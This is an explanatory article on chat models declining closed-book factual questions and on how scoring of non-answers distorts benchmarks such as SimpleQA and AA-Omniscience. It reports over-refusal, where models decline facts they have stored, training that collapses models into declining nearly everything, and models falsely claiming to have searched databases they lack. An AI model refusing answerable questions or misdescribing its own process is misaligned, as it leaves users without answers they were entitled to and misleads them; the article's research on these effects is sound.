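# Non-answers from chat models to factual questions, and how they distort knowledge benchmarks

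## What a closed-book knowledge test measures, and what counts as a non-answer

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. In training, it also picks up facts, such as capitals, birth dates and prize winners. A closed-book question tests for such facts. The tester gives the model a factual question but no documents, search engine or other tools, so the answer has to come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The name comes from a comparison with school exams. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) compares a system that may consult an outside source to a student in an open-book exam, and tests models without such a source.

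Researchers use such tests to compare models by asking a few thousand questions and counting the right answers. But chat models, the kind most people use, often respond to a factual question with an apology, a statement of ignorance or a suggestion to look elsewhere. Any reply that commits to no answer is a non-answer. Whoever runs the test has to decide how to score non-answers, and that decision can change which of two models ranks higher.

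### One question, two kinds of model

A base model has been trained only to continue text, so researchers get a fact out of it by giving it text to complete instead of asking a question. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) shows how to do this with a three-line prompt. The first line gives the total area of Lake Victoria, the second gives the area of the Bodensee, and the third, about a lake in north-west Russia, breaks off after "The total area of Vygozero is". Almost any text that opened this way would continue with a number, so the base model gives one too, though it may be right or wildly off.

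A chat model starts as a base model and then goes through further training, on example conversations and on feedback, until it behaves like an assistant. (The literature also calls it instruction-tuned.) A user can simply type "What is the total area of Vygozero?" The chat model may give the same number. It may also apologise, say that it has no reliable figure for this lake, and recommend a geographical database. From that second reply alone nobody can tell whether the number is in the weights.

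The contrast has exceptions, because a base model will produce something like a non-answer if its prompt makes one likely. Some questions can lack an answer, such as which city a person died in, if that person is still alive. For these, Khalil and Mourad put "none" in about a third of the example lines, and the base model could then answer "none" too, which they count as abstaining.

### Three things a test may be meant to measure

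A correct answer on a closed-book test is strong evidence that the model's parameters contain the fact. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) says the closed-book setting ensures this, but the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a small Microsoft model, points out that a model that always guesses will get some questions right by accident. A missing answer is poor evidence that the model lacks the fact, and how much this matters depends on what the tester wanted to find out.

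A closed-book test can aim to measure stored knowledge, meaning the facts a model can produce from its weights under some way of asking, whether or not it states them by default. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) call this parametric factuality. They warn against running their test with search switched on, because models then score almost perfectly and the result doesn't measure what is in their weights. Whether a model produces a stored fact can depend on the prompt. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a base model had answered correctly and its fine-tuned version had not. A prompt with four worked examples recovered correct answers to 90.0% of them.

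In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts tested but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. When the models reasoned before answering, the failures fell to 11–12%. *Inside-Out* (2025) also examines models' intermediate computations. Across three models, a classifier using these computations ranked right answers above wrong ones more accurately than any method that used only output probabilities, with an average relative gap of 40%. This is a broader notion of knowledge than the one above, because it includes facts that a classifier can detect even if the model cannot yet produce them.

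A tester may instead want to measure what a user gets by default from the first reply to a plain question. A non-answer is then a failure, whatever its cause. *FanOutQA* (2024), a benchmark of questions that each draw on several documents, included a closed-book run in which OpenAI's GPT models often refused to answer, citing a lack of real-time data. *FanOutQA* counted these refusals as errors, along with invented answers. This is fair from the perspective of a user who wanted an answer, but the error count does not measure what the GPT models had stored.

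The remaining aim is reliability, which means being right when the model answers. On this view, a non-answer is better than a wrong answer. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety and security tests, uses the questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's 2024 benchmark. It reports the percentage of replies that are either correct or admit uncertainty.

A hypothetical case in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* shows how much this aim can conflict with the others. A small model guesses at every question and gets 6% right and 94% wrong. After training to discourage invented answers, it gets 3% right and 3% wrong and declines the other 94%. Its score under the *aiXamine* rule rises from 6 to 97, although a count of right answers would suggest that it had lost half its knowledge. Phi-4's developers prefer the second behaviour, and they say they deliberately changed their own model in this direction even though it lowered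 the benchmark score somewhat. Scoring should reflect this preference only up to a point, though, because a model that declined every question would get 100 under the *aiXamine* rule.

### The kinds of non-answer

Non-answers come in several forms, and it is hard to tell their cause from their wording. The most useful division comes from *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024), which separates refusals because the model cannot do something from refusals because it should not. Its "cannot" category includes four kinds of missing information: events after the training data ends, things nobody knows, facts that were available but absent from the training data, and necessary context that the request leaves out.

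The plainest non-answer is "I don't know the answer to that question", in which the model claims only ignorance. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced SimpleQA, gives it as one example of a reply that doesn't attempt the question.

"I apologize, but I could not find that" is odder, because it implies a search. In an example from Haas and colleagues, a model asked for the full name of Juan Guzmán, a Colombian footballer born in 1988, replied that it had been unable to find him "in the major soccer databases I have access to". Their benchmark runs without tools, so the model had no database to search. The same words can be true in other settings. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG* (2024) covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program first fetches documents and passes them to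 the model. There, "I couldn't find an answer to your question in the search results" describes an actual search. In a closed-book test it amounts to "I don't know", and a reader who takes it literally will wrongly conclude that the databases lack the answer.

A similar kind of non-answer is a claim that the information does not exist. Another question in Haas and colleagues is how many years Burt worked in his department in the television series *Severance*. The reference answer is 7, but the model replied that the show never states the exact number. This reply doesn't commit to an answer, but it does make a claim about the show, which is false if the reference answer is right.

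Another kind of non-answer is advice to look elsewhere, such as "please browse the internet yourself", one of the samples in Wei and colleagues. Requests for context, such as "I need more context about which Obama you are talking about", look more cooperative. They are sometimes reasonable, for example when a question is about a footballer with a common name. But SimpleQA's writers had to word each question so that only one answer fitted, so these requests are rarely justified there.

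A policy refusal is a "should not" non-answer: the model declines because the topic is restricted for safety or privacy, so the refusal does not show whether the fact is in its weights. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024) reports a less clear case, in which the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat, an older chat model from Meta, had to complete the sentence "Hang got married to [BLANK]." The model said that it did not have the information, then added that one should respect people's privacy, which combines "cannot" with "should not". Von Recum and colleagues found enough mixed replies like this that they gave up on mutually exclusive categories. Knowledge tests can face the same problem, because SimpleQA asks whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985.

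An apology is not a separate type of non-answer, though it is what many people notice first. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classify refusals by the reason given (none, lack of capacity, policy, ethics) and treat an apology as an optional addition to any of them. They studied harmful requests, not trivia, but the distinction also applies to factual questions, since a model can decline without apologizing or apologize and then answer.

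A hedged answer differs from a non-answer because it commits to an answer, and SimpleQA grades it as it would a confident one. The benchmark's grader, a language model that labels each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted, is instructed to mark "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" as correct when the question is about Barack Obama's daughters. It is also instructed to mark a reply as incorrect if it says that one of the children may be called James. The refusal detector in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG*, by contrast, treats any expression of being unable to respond as a refusal, even if the answer follows in the next sentence.

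### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

Much of the evidence about non-answers comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" OpenAI hired people, whom it calls AI trainers, to browse the web and write the questions. Each question had to be answerable as of the end of 2023 and have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. The writers also had to provide a web page that supported the answer.

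A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed and their sources came from at least two different websites. As a last check, a third trainer answered a random sample of 1,000 questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of these answers as wrong. Wei and colleagues reviewed the 56 by hand and attributed 15 to grader errors and 13 to mistakes by the third trainer. The other 28 came from defects in the questions, such as ambiguous wording or disagreement between reputable sources. They therefore estimate that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty.

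That figure covers wrong or ambiguous questions but not uneven topic coverage. Haas and colleagues found 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They removed near-duplicates, conflicting sources and other problems, and balanced the topics. This left 1,000 questions, which they call SimpleQA Verified.

The difficulty rule is the most relevant to non-answers. While writing a question, the trainer looked at four replies to it from OpenAI models and labelled each one correct, incorrect or not attempted. At least one had to be incorrect, or the trainer had to write a new question. For most of the work, all four replies came from versions of GPT-4; towards the end, one came from GPT-3.5 instead. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) states the requirement a little more loosely, saying that most questions had to "induce hallucinations" from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5.

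This rule removed questions that all four replies got right, because they were too easy. It also removed any question that all four models declined, however hard it was, because none of the replies was incorrect. SimpleQA therefore seems to over-represent questions on which these particular models guess wrongly and under-represent questions they decline, though Wei and colleagues do not draw this inference. If so, a GPT-4 model's attempt rate on SimpleQA, meaning the share of questions to which it commits to an answer, is probably higher than it would be on equally obscure questions that had not been filtered this way.

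Nobody outside OpenAI can say how large the effect is. A question qualified if one of four replies was wrong, so the other three may have been non-answers, and the paper doesn't report how many questions were excluded because every model declined. Wei and colleagues checked whether the test was hard only for OpenAI's models and found that Anthropic's Claude models did not score very high either. This suggests that the test is hard for other models too, but it doesn't show whether the questions lead Claude to guess as much as GPT-4 did.

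### Two models with the same 40 facts

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, models A and B have each stored the answers to the same 40, and neither ever guesses correctly. Model A answers every question, while model B declines 50, including 10 whose answers it has stored.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers stored | 40 | 40 |
| Correct replies | 40 | 30 |
| Wrong replies | 60 | 20 |
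| Non-answers | 0 | 50 |
| Overall correct (correct replies out of all questions) | 40% | 30% |
| Correct given attempted (correct replies out of those attempted) | 40% | 60% |

Model A scores higher on overall correct and Model B on correct given attempted, although they have stored exactly the same facts. Model B's scores depend on its 10 false refusals, the non-answers to questions it would have got right if it had had to answer. If *d* is the number of false refusals, Model B's overall correct is (40 − *d*)/100 and its correct given attempted is (40 − *d*)/50. If it declined at random, *d* would be about 20, and the two figures would be about 20% and 40%. With no false refusals, they would be 40% and 80%. So Model B can at best tie with Model A on overall correct, and it scores higher on correct given attempted whenever it picks the questions to decline better than chance would. Neither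 figure shows that both models have stored 40 answers. To find the missing 10, a tester would have to run the 50 declined questions again and make Model B answer.

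## Why chat models decline questions that base models would complete

If a base model completes the sentence about Vygozero with a figure but the chat model built from it apologises, later training must have changed which reply is more likely. Developers usually first fine-tune the base model on example conversations, adjusting its weights to make the example replies more probable. They then have people or programs judge the model's own replies, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Some developers also add training material to teach the model to decline questions it would get wrong. Any of these steps can lead the model to decline questions it would have got right.

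### Copying the examples

Fine-tuning on example conversations trains a model to imitate the replies in them, regardless of whether the model has stored the relevant facts. If the example reply to an obscure question is an apology, the model learns to apologise in response to similar questions, including some it could have answered.

The same process can also make models less likely to decline. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argue in *R-Tuning* that ordinary fine-tuning teaches models to guess, because every example question comes with an answer, even when the fact isn't in the model's weights. They fine-tuned three small models on correct answers only, then asked them questions that have no answer, such as how long an invented animal called the Leogoteo lives. The prompt allowed the models to refuse, but they refused only 1% to 35% of the questions, depending on the model and the question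 set. So imitation mainly produces non-answers when the examples contain them.

When the fine-tuning examples do contain stock refusal phrases, those phrases seem to matter a lot. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, showed this for safety refusals. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 unsafe requests. In one version of the data, each reply to an unsafe request opened with a sentence like "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then explained the danger. Another version kept only the explanation. They then tested the models on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon.

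Meta's Llama-3.1-8B fully complied with 39% of one set of harmless questions that sound harmful after training with a stock refusal sentence. The figure rose to 60% when the sentence was moved to the end of the reply, and to 71% when the model was trained on explanations alone. In all three cases, the model complied with no more than 6% of requests that really were harmful. Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusals make a model react to surface cues, such as an alarming verb. They did not test factual questions, but "I don't know" is also a stock phrase, and an unfamiliar name could work as a surface cue there.

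Imitation might also explain why a model without a search engine responds that it "could not find" a footballer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, describes training on conversations in which the model calls a search engine, including some in which the search returns nothing satisfactory. A model trained on such conversations could reuse their wording when it has no search tool. This is only a guess, and the report doesn't discuss it.

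### What raters reward

In preference training, human raters typically compare two replies to the same message. Developers then train a reward model, a second model that predicts which reply the raters would choose, and use its scores to adjust the chat model. The effect on non-answers depends on what the raters prefer. A rater who doesn't look up the facts may prefer a confident wrong date to an admission of ignorance because the date looks more helpful, while one who has time to check and instructions to penalize errors would choose the admission.

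Direct evidence on how human raters make this choice is hard to find. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) searched for phrases such as "I don't know", "not sure" and "Sorry" in replies from Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had already put through preference training. They found very few, so preference training of that kind evidently didn't make the model decline much. This evidence is indirect and comes from one 2023 model, and a keyword search will miss some non-answers.

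### Training "I don't know" on unknown facts

Cheng and colleagues then trained the same model to decline, using questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia collection. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Sample ten answers from the model to each question.
2. Mark an answer correct if it contains the reference answer. (On TriviaQA, this simple check agrees with human graders about 90% of the time.)
3. Label the question "known" if all ten answers are correct, and "unknown" otherwise.
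4. Pair each known question with one of the model's own correct answers, and each unknown question with a fixed sentence that begins "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge".
5. Fine-tune the model on all these pairs.

Zhang and colleagues did something similar with base models, but took only one answer per question. Their main method keeps the correct answer in every training example and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure". A variant produces real non-answers by replacing the answer to each unknown question with one of 16 stock phrases. When asked where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died (Paris), a model trained this way replied that it was impossible to know. "It is impossible to know" is one of the 16 phrases, though the reply reads like a claim about the historical record.

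Meta used a version of this procedure for Llama 3. Its developers took a passage from the pretraining data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about it. They sampled several answers, and Llama 3 judged whether each was informative and whether it was correct according to the passage. Where the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal as the training example. Meta's stated principle was that this stage should teach the model to "know what it knows" instead of adding facts. Because the questions come from the pretraining data, the model learns to decline questions about facts it has seen but can't reproduce.

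All three procedures depend on labels that are only roughly right. A lucky guess can make a question count as known, especially if the tester takes only one answer. Cheng and colleagues count a question as unknown even if the model gets it right nine times out of ten, so the model learns to decline it. When they lowered the required number of correct answers, the model answered more questions.

### How many known facts the trained models declined

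By this strict standard, 45.05% of the 11,313 test questions counted as known to Llama-2-7b-chat. After fine-tuning to decline unknown questions, the model declined 84% of them. It also declined about 43% of the known questions, or 19.24% of the whole test. The number of false refusals was probably higher, because some of the "unknown" questions it declined were ones it usually got right.

Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on labels from other models. It then declined about 61% of the questions it knew with labels from Mistral-7B-Instruct, and about 81% with labels from Baichuan2-7B-chat. These labels reflect little of what Llama has stored, so it was largely copying the form of a refusal. But both sets of labels also had many "I don't know" examples, which expl, in part, the increase. Cheng and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to these examples.

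The published figures for the stock-phrase variant in *R-Tuning* allow a similar calculation. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the base model LLaMA-7B answered 37.8% correctly. After fine-tuning, the model attempted 44.1% of the questions. The base model had answered 72.2% of those correctly, or 31.9% of the whole test. The fine-tuned model therefore declined 16% of the questions that the base model got right, or 5.9% of the whole test.

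| Model | Question topics | Base model correct | Attempt rate after tuning | Share of base model's correct answers then declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | Same as in training | 36.2% | 44.7% | 12% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | New | 30.2% | 40.8% | 37% |
| LLaMA-7B | Same as in training | 37.8% | 44.1% | 16% |
| LLaMA-7B | New | 34.4% | 28.1% | 49% |
| LLaMA-13B | Same as in training | 41.5% | 44.0% | 17% |
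| LLaMA-13B | New | 34.5% | 30.2% | 40% |

Some of the base models' correct answers were lucky guesses, so the questions that the tuned models declined did not all involve stored facts. Even so, the difference between familiar and new topics is large. Before tuning, LLaMA-7B was right almost as often on new topics as on familiar ones. After tuning, it attempted far fewer questions on new topics and declined half of those it had previously answered correctly.

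Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks, and the stock-phrase models refused at least 97% of the unanswerable questions. But on answerable questions about new topics, the models' tendency to decline carried over better than their ability to choose which questions to decline. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which traces non-answers to individual training examples, also cites earlier findings that abstention learned through fine-tuning transfers poorly between subjects.

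Preference training can undo some of the damage if the preferences depend on what the model knows. Cheng and colleagues built such preferences by rule, without human raters. For questions the model knew, they ranked the correct answer above "I don't know". For questions it didn't know, they ranked "I don't know" above its wrong answer. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. The share of all questions answered correctly rose from 28.57% to 39.30%. The share that the model didn't know and declined fell from 46.19% to 38.59%, so it also became more likely to answer questions it didn't know.

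### Scoring right, declined and wrong answers differently

More recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies during training and a program scores them. A common method samples a group of replies to the same question and makes the above-average ones more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) shows that this can't teach a model to decline if the score has only two values, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score −1 and training favours neither. *TruthRL* therefore scores a correct answer +1, a non-answer 0 and a wrong answer −1, so that training favours declining over a wrong answer but not over a correct one.

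The model should be less willing to answer when the penalty for errors is higher. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a non-answer 0 and a wrong answer −λ, and the model has a probability *p* of being right. Answering has an expected score of *p* − λ(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if λ is less than *p*/(1 − *p*). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

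*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tests this threshold on a small chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with school maths problems. The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the threshold was 2.34. After training with penalties below it, the model declined 1% to 3% of problems, about the same as before. After training with a penalty four times the threshold, it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight trial attempts.

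That last result differs from what the formula recommends for each problem separately. A penalty of about 9.4 makes answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above roughly 90%, and the problems with eight correct attempts probably met that threshold. The model seems to have learned one policy for all problems instead of judging each one separately. Maths problems require calculation as well as recall, so the figures may not carry over to trivia, but a developer who sets the penalty too high could plausibly get the same collapse there.

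*KARL* (2026) reports that the ordinary scores of +1, 0 and −1 can also make a model decline nearly everything, because on hard questions many groups of replies contain only wrong answers and non-answers. Since the method compares replies within a group and rescales the differences, even a slight advantage for the non-answer pushes the model towards declining. Groups with a correct answer push the other way but have less influence on this part of the training. Once every reply in a group is a non-answer, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing more from that question.

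Such a collapse is avoidable. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the score for "I don't know" and found that moderate values cut wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. But if developers choose different values, two models with the same stored facts could finish training with very different attempt rates.

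### What happens inside the model

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the internal signals behind these replies. They applied sparse autoencoders to the base version of Google's Gemma 2. These split a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which correspond to something a person can recognise. The researchers asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong.

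Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the unknown-name features responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men", so a small change to a famous name was enough to activate it.

They then changed the strength of these features in the chat version of Gemma 2, whose training had included examples of refusals. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature in the 2-billion-parameter model, it declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. They could also make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the weights so the model could no longer produce the "unknown" signal, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the "known" feature had a smaller effect on the refusal rate, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to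 discuss.

Because the features came from the base model, chat training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B. Strengthening the "unknown" feature also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model that help retrieve facts about it. So the same signal may both trigger a non-answer and make recall harder.

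*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the chat format, the model continued with pickleball. When asked about Batkin's sport in the chat format, it apologised and said that it could find no definitive record of him. With the same weights, the change of format alone was enough to turn a guess into a non-answer.

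The researchers propose that the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features by default. An unfamiliar name, such as Batkin, strengthens these features. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that suppress them, so the model answers. To test this, the researchers activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave words such as "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

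This mechanism can fail in two directions because recognising a name isn't the same as having the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined. The opposite error would be a false refusal, where the fact is in the weights but the name activates these features too weakly to override the default refusal. The model also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the project, and this may be an example. Lindsey and colleagues did not test whether the model had stored the title of any of his papers, so declining may have been justified.

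The account is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. Still, two teams using different models found that changing a signal for familiar names could change whether the model answered.

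### Base models refuse too

One objection to this account is that base models also refuse requests, before any chat training. Researchers gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, using prompts formatted as a conversation with an assistant. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. In Qwen and Gemma, an internal direction linked to refusal had similar effects in the base and chat versions, which again suggests that chat training strengthens something already present.

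A common reply is that recent base models aren't trained only on ordinary web text. Qwen2's developers generated some of its pretraining data with earlier Qwen models and mixed in examples of instructions, and Qwen 1.5 may have had similar data. Web pages collected since late 2022 can also contain conversations with ChatGPT. A base model trained on such text has already been trained on examples of assistants refusing.

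ChatGPT text in the training data probably explains some of the refusals but not all of them. The web pages used to train LLaMA 1 predate ChatGPT, but the model still refused about half of the requests, often bluntly or by claiming that it didn't understand. Pythia 12B, trained on an older public text collection, refused 13% of the requests, and all of them when the prompt opened by describing a chat with a helpful and polite AI assistant. People also apologise and plead ignorance online, so a base model can learn that such replies are likely in some conversations.

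The experiment covered only harmful requests, and base models seem much less inclined to decline factual questions. Zhang and colleagues also gave their questions without answers to LLaMA-7B before any fine-tuning. The prompt allowed it to refuse, but it refused only 2% to 17% of the questions, depending on the question set. The range across all three of their base models was 2% to 28%. The two experiments used different prompts and methods for detecting refusals, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. The effect of the prompt on Pythia suggests that a chat format may itself bring out refusals, which is a good reason to test a base model with a sentence to complete, as Khalil and Mourad did for Vygozero.

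## How often chat models decline, and how the prompt changes the rate

Most of the models in the last section were small, and they declined because researchers had trained them to. In published tests, widely used chat models decline anywhere from almost none to well over half of the questions. Part of that range comes from the tests themselves, because models decline more often when the questions are obscure or the prompt invites them to decline. Readers therefore need to know a test's questions and instructions to interpret its rate.

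### From ChatGPT to the 2025 cross-evaluation

In 2023, Min, Krishna and colleagues asked several models to write short biographies for *FActScore*, a test that splits each biography into single facts and checks them against Wikipedia. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote a biography for nearly everyone on the list, while ChatGPT wrote one for about 86% of the people and declined the rest. The score covers only the biographies a model writes, so declining did not lower ChatGPT's score.

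In *Head-to-Tail* (2023), Sun, Xu and colleagues asked models short questions about famous, less famous and obscure subjects. They told each model to reply "unsure" if it didn't know, and counted such replies as "missing", separately from correct and wrong answers. Because the missing rate depends partly on this instruction, it isn't comparable with ChatGPT's 14% in *FActScore*, where the prompt only asked for a biography.

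In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's public models. In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, which didn't allow web browsing, Anthropic's Claude models declined as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer and gave more wrong answers. OpenAI took the refusals as a sign that the Claude models were aware of their uncertainty, but said that refusing so often made them less useful and that their accuracy was still low when they did answer.

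The 70% rate was the highest in those tests, and the questions were hard for a model without a search engine.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models from many companies, ran a much larger comparison. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed-book test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences. The questions are meant to be answerable only by an expert in the field.

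A program took facts from authoritative publications, turned each into a question with a short, exact answer, and then revised or discarded the faulty questions. One early draft asked which case had addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases have, so the program narrowed the question to a 2020 Privy Council decision. It discarded a question about the date the Python 3.13 documentation last changed, because the answer depended on one particular source. The firm also tested models from several laboratories to make sure the questions were hard enough.

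Fewer than 2% of the questions have answers that first became public in 2025, so a model with slightly older training data has little extra reason to decline.

The instructions affect the rate more. Before each question, the tester tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and says that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. The resulting rates therefore measure how often models decline when explicitly asked to be careful. A user who types the same question into a chat window gives no such warning, and would presumably get fewer non-answers.

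A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a reliable table, the reply counts as not attempted.

Each model answers the full set once. Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times for a sample of models, and the overall scores hardly changed, so random variation between runs is a minor concern for totals of this size.

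### Getting the non-answers out of the published figures

Artificial Analysis publishes two main percentages for each model. One, accuracy, is the same as overall correct. The other is the hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It divides the wrong answers by all questions that the model did not get fully right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

A hallucination rate of 26% means that, of the questions the model didn't get fully right, it gave a wrong answer to 26% and a non-answer or a partial answer to the other 74%. The rate is not the percentage of all the model's replies that are wrong.

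The two figures together give an estimate of how often the model declined. The share of questions that it did not get fully right is 1 − accuracy. Multiplying this by 1 − hallucination rate removes the wrong answers and leaves the non-answers and partial answers:

(1 − accuracy) × (1 − hallucination rate)

Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it declined about 62% of all questions (0.84 × 0.74). OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it declined about 12% (0.61 × 0.19).

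| Model, November 2025 | Overall correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Non-answers and partial answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 62% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 31% | 33% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 22% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 12% |

The entries for Claude 4.1 Opus are based on its overall score of 4.8, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It answered 36% of questions correctly, so it must have answered about 31% wrongly.

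The last column slightly overstates non-answers because it includes partial answers. Jackson and colleagues, who count partial answers as attempts, report that the lowest attempt rate among their 36 models was 42% and the next lowest was 65%. Claude 4.5 Haiku's correct and wrong answers add up to 38%, so it is almost certainly the model at 42%, with partial answers making up the other 4%. To reach 65%, it would have needed partial answers to more than a quarter of the questions. If Haiku is the model at 42%, it declined 58% of the questions, and no other model declined more than 35%.

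GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the same accuracy, but GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to about half of all questions and Grok 4 to about two fifths. A table of accuracy alone would not show this difference. Haiku's accuracy was 16%, less than half that of either model, but it declined so many questions that this is only a lower limit on what it could have got right. It may well have stored less than half as much as either of them, since small models generally store less, but the accuracy figures are not enough to establish that.

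General ability was a poor predictor of which models declined. The open model gpt-oss-120b did well on the firm's index of overall capability but had a high hallucination rate. Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B had a low rate, although it ranks below newer models on most other tests. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little factual knowledge that decline readily could suit systems with a search tool, because the questions they can't answer can be passed to the tool.

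### Models tested in 2026

The lowest hallucination rates fell quickly after the launch. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed 17% as the lowest, for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20. In September, the lowest figure on its *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. That model has about a billion parameters, too few for expert knowledge of 42 topics. It got 1% because it gave wrong answers to almost none of the questions it didn't answer correctly, which is easy for a model that declines nearly everything.

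Frontier models can also decline more often without becoming less accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, both at maximum effort, the setting that allows the longest reasoning before a reply. The hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%, and accuracy rose by 4 points. A 92% rate means Sol gave non-answers or partial answers to at most about 8% of all questions. For Astra, the share was roughly 18% or more, given that no version of it scored above 44 overall. Either the extra non-answers mostly replaced wrong answers, or Astra's greater knowledge made up for the correct answers it withheld. The published totals aren't detailed enough to distinguish these explanations.

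In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced AA-Omniscience v1.1, a revised test with 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The firm says it removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and fixed some that were ambiguous or wrong. It also changed the grader from a Gemini model to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The firm warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one.

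The results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page are the best starting point for current models, though the page highlights only the top three on each measure. The missing entries can often be worked out. If the overall score and the hallucination rate are both known, then

accuracy = (score + hallucination rate) / (1 + hallucination rate)

with all three written as fractions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at high effort, had the best overall score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. That puts its accuracy at 0.65/1.11, or about 59%. It gave a wrong answer to only about 5% of all questions, and a non-answer or partial answer to about 37%.

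| Model and effort, v1.1 | Overall correct | Hallucination rate | Non-answers and partial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | at most 49% | 4% | at least 49% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | about 59% | 11% | about 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | at least 66% | 59% | at most 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 69% | about 10% |

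Some of these estimates are firmer than others. Claude Fable 5.1's entries follow from its published accuracy of 68% and overall score of 46. Claude Opus 5.5's entries follow from its score of 48 and the 50% hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis reported in late October. Argon scored no higher than 46, the third-place score, which sets an upper limit on its accuracy.

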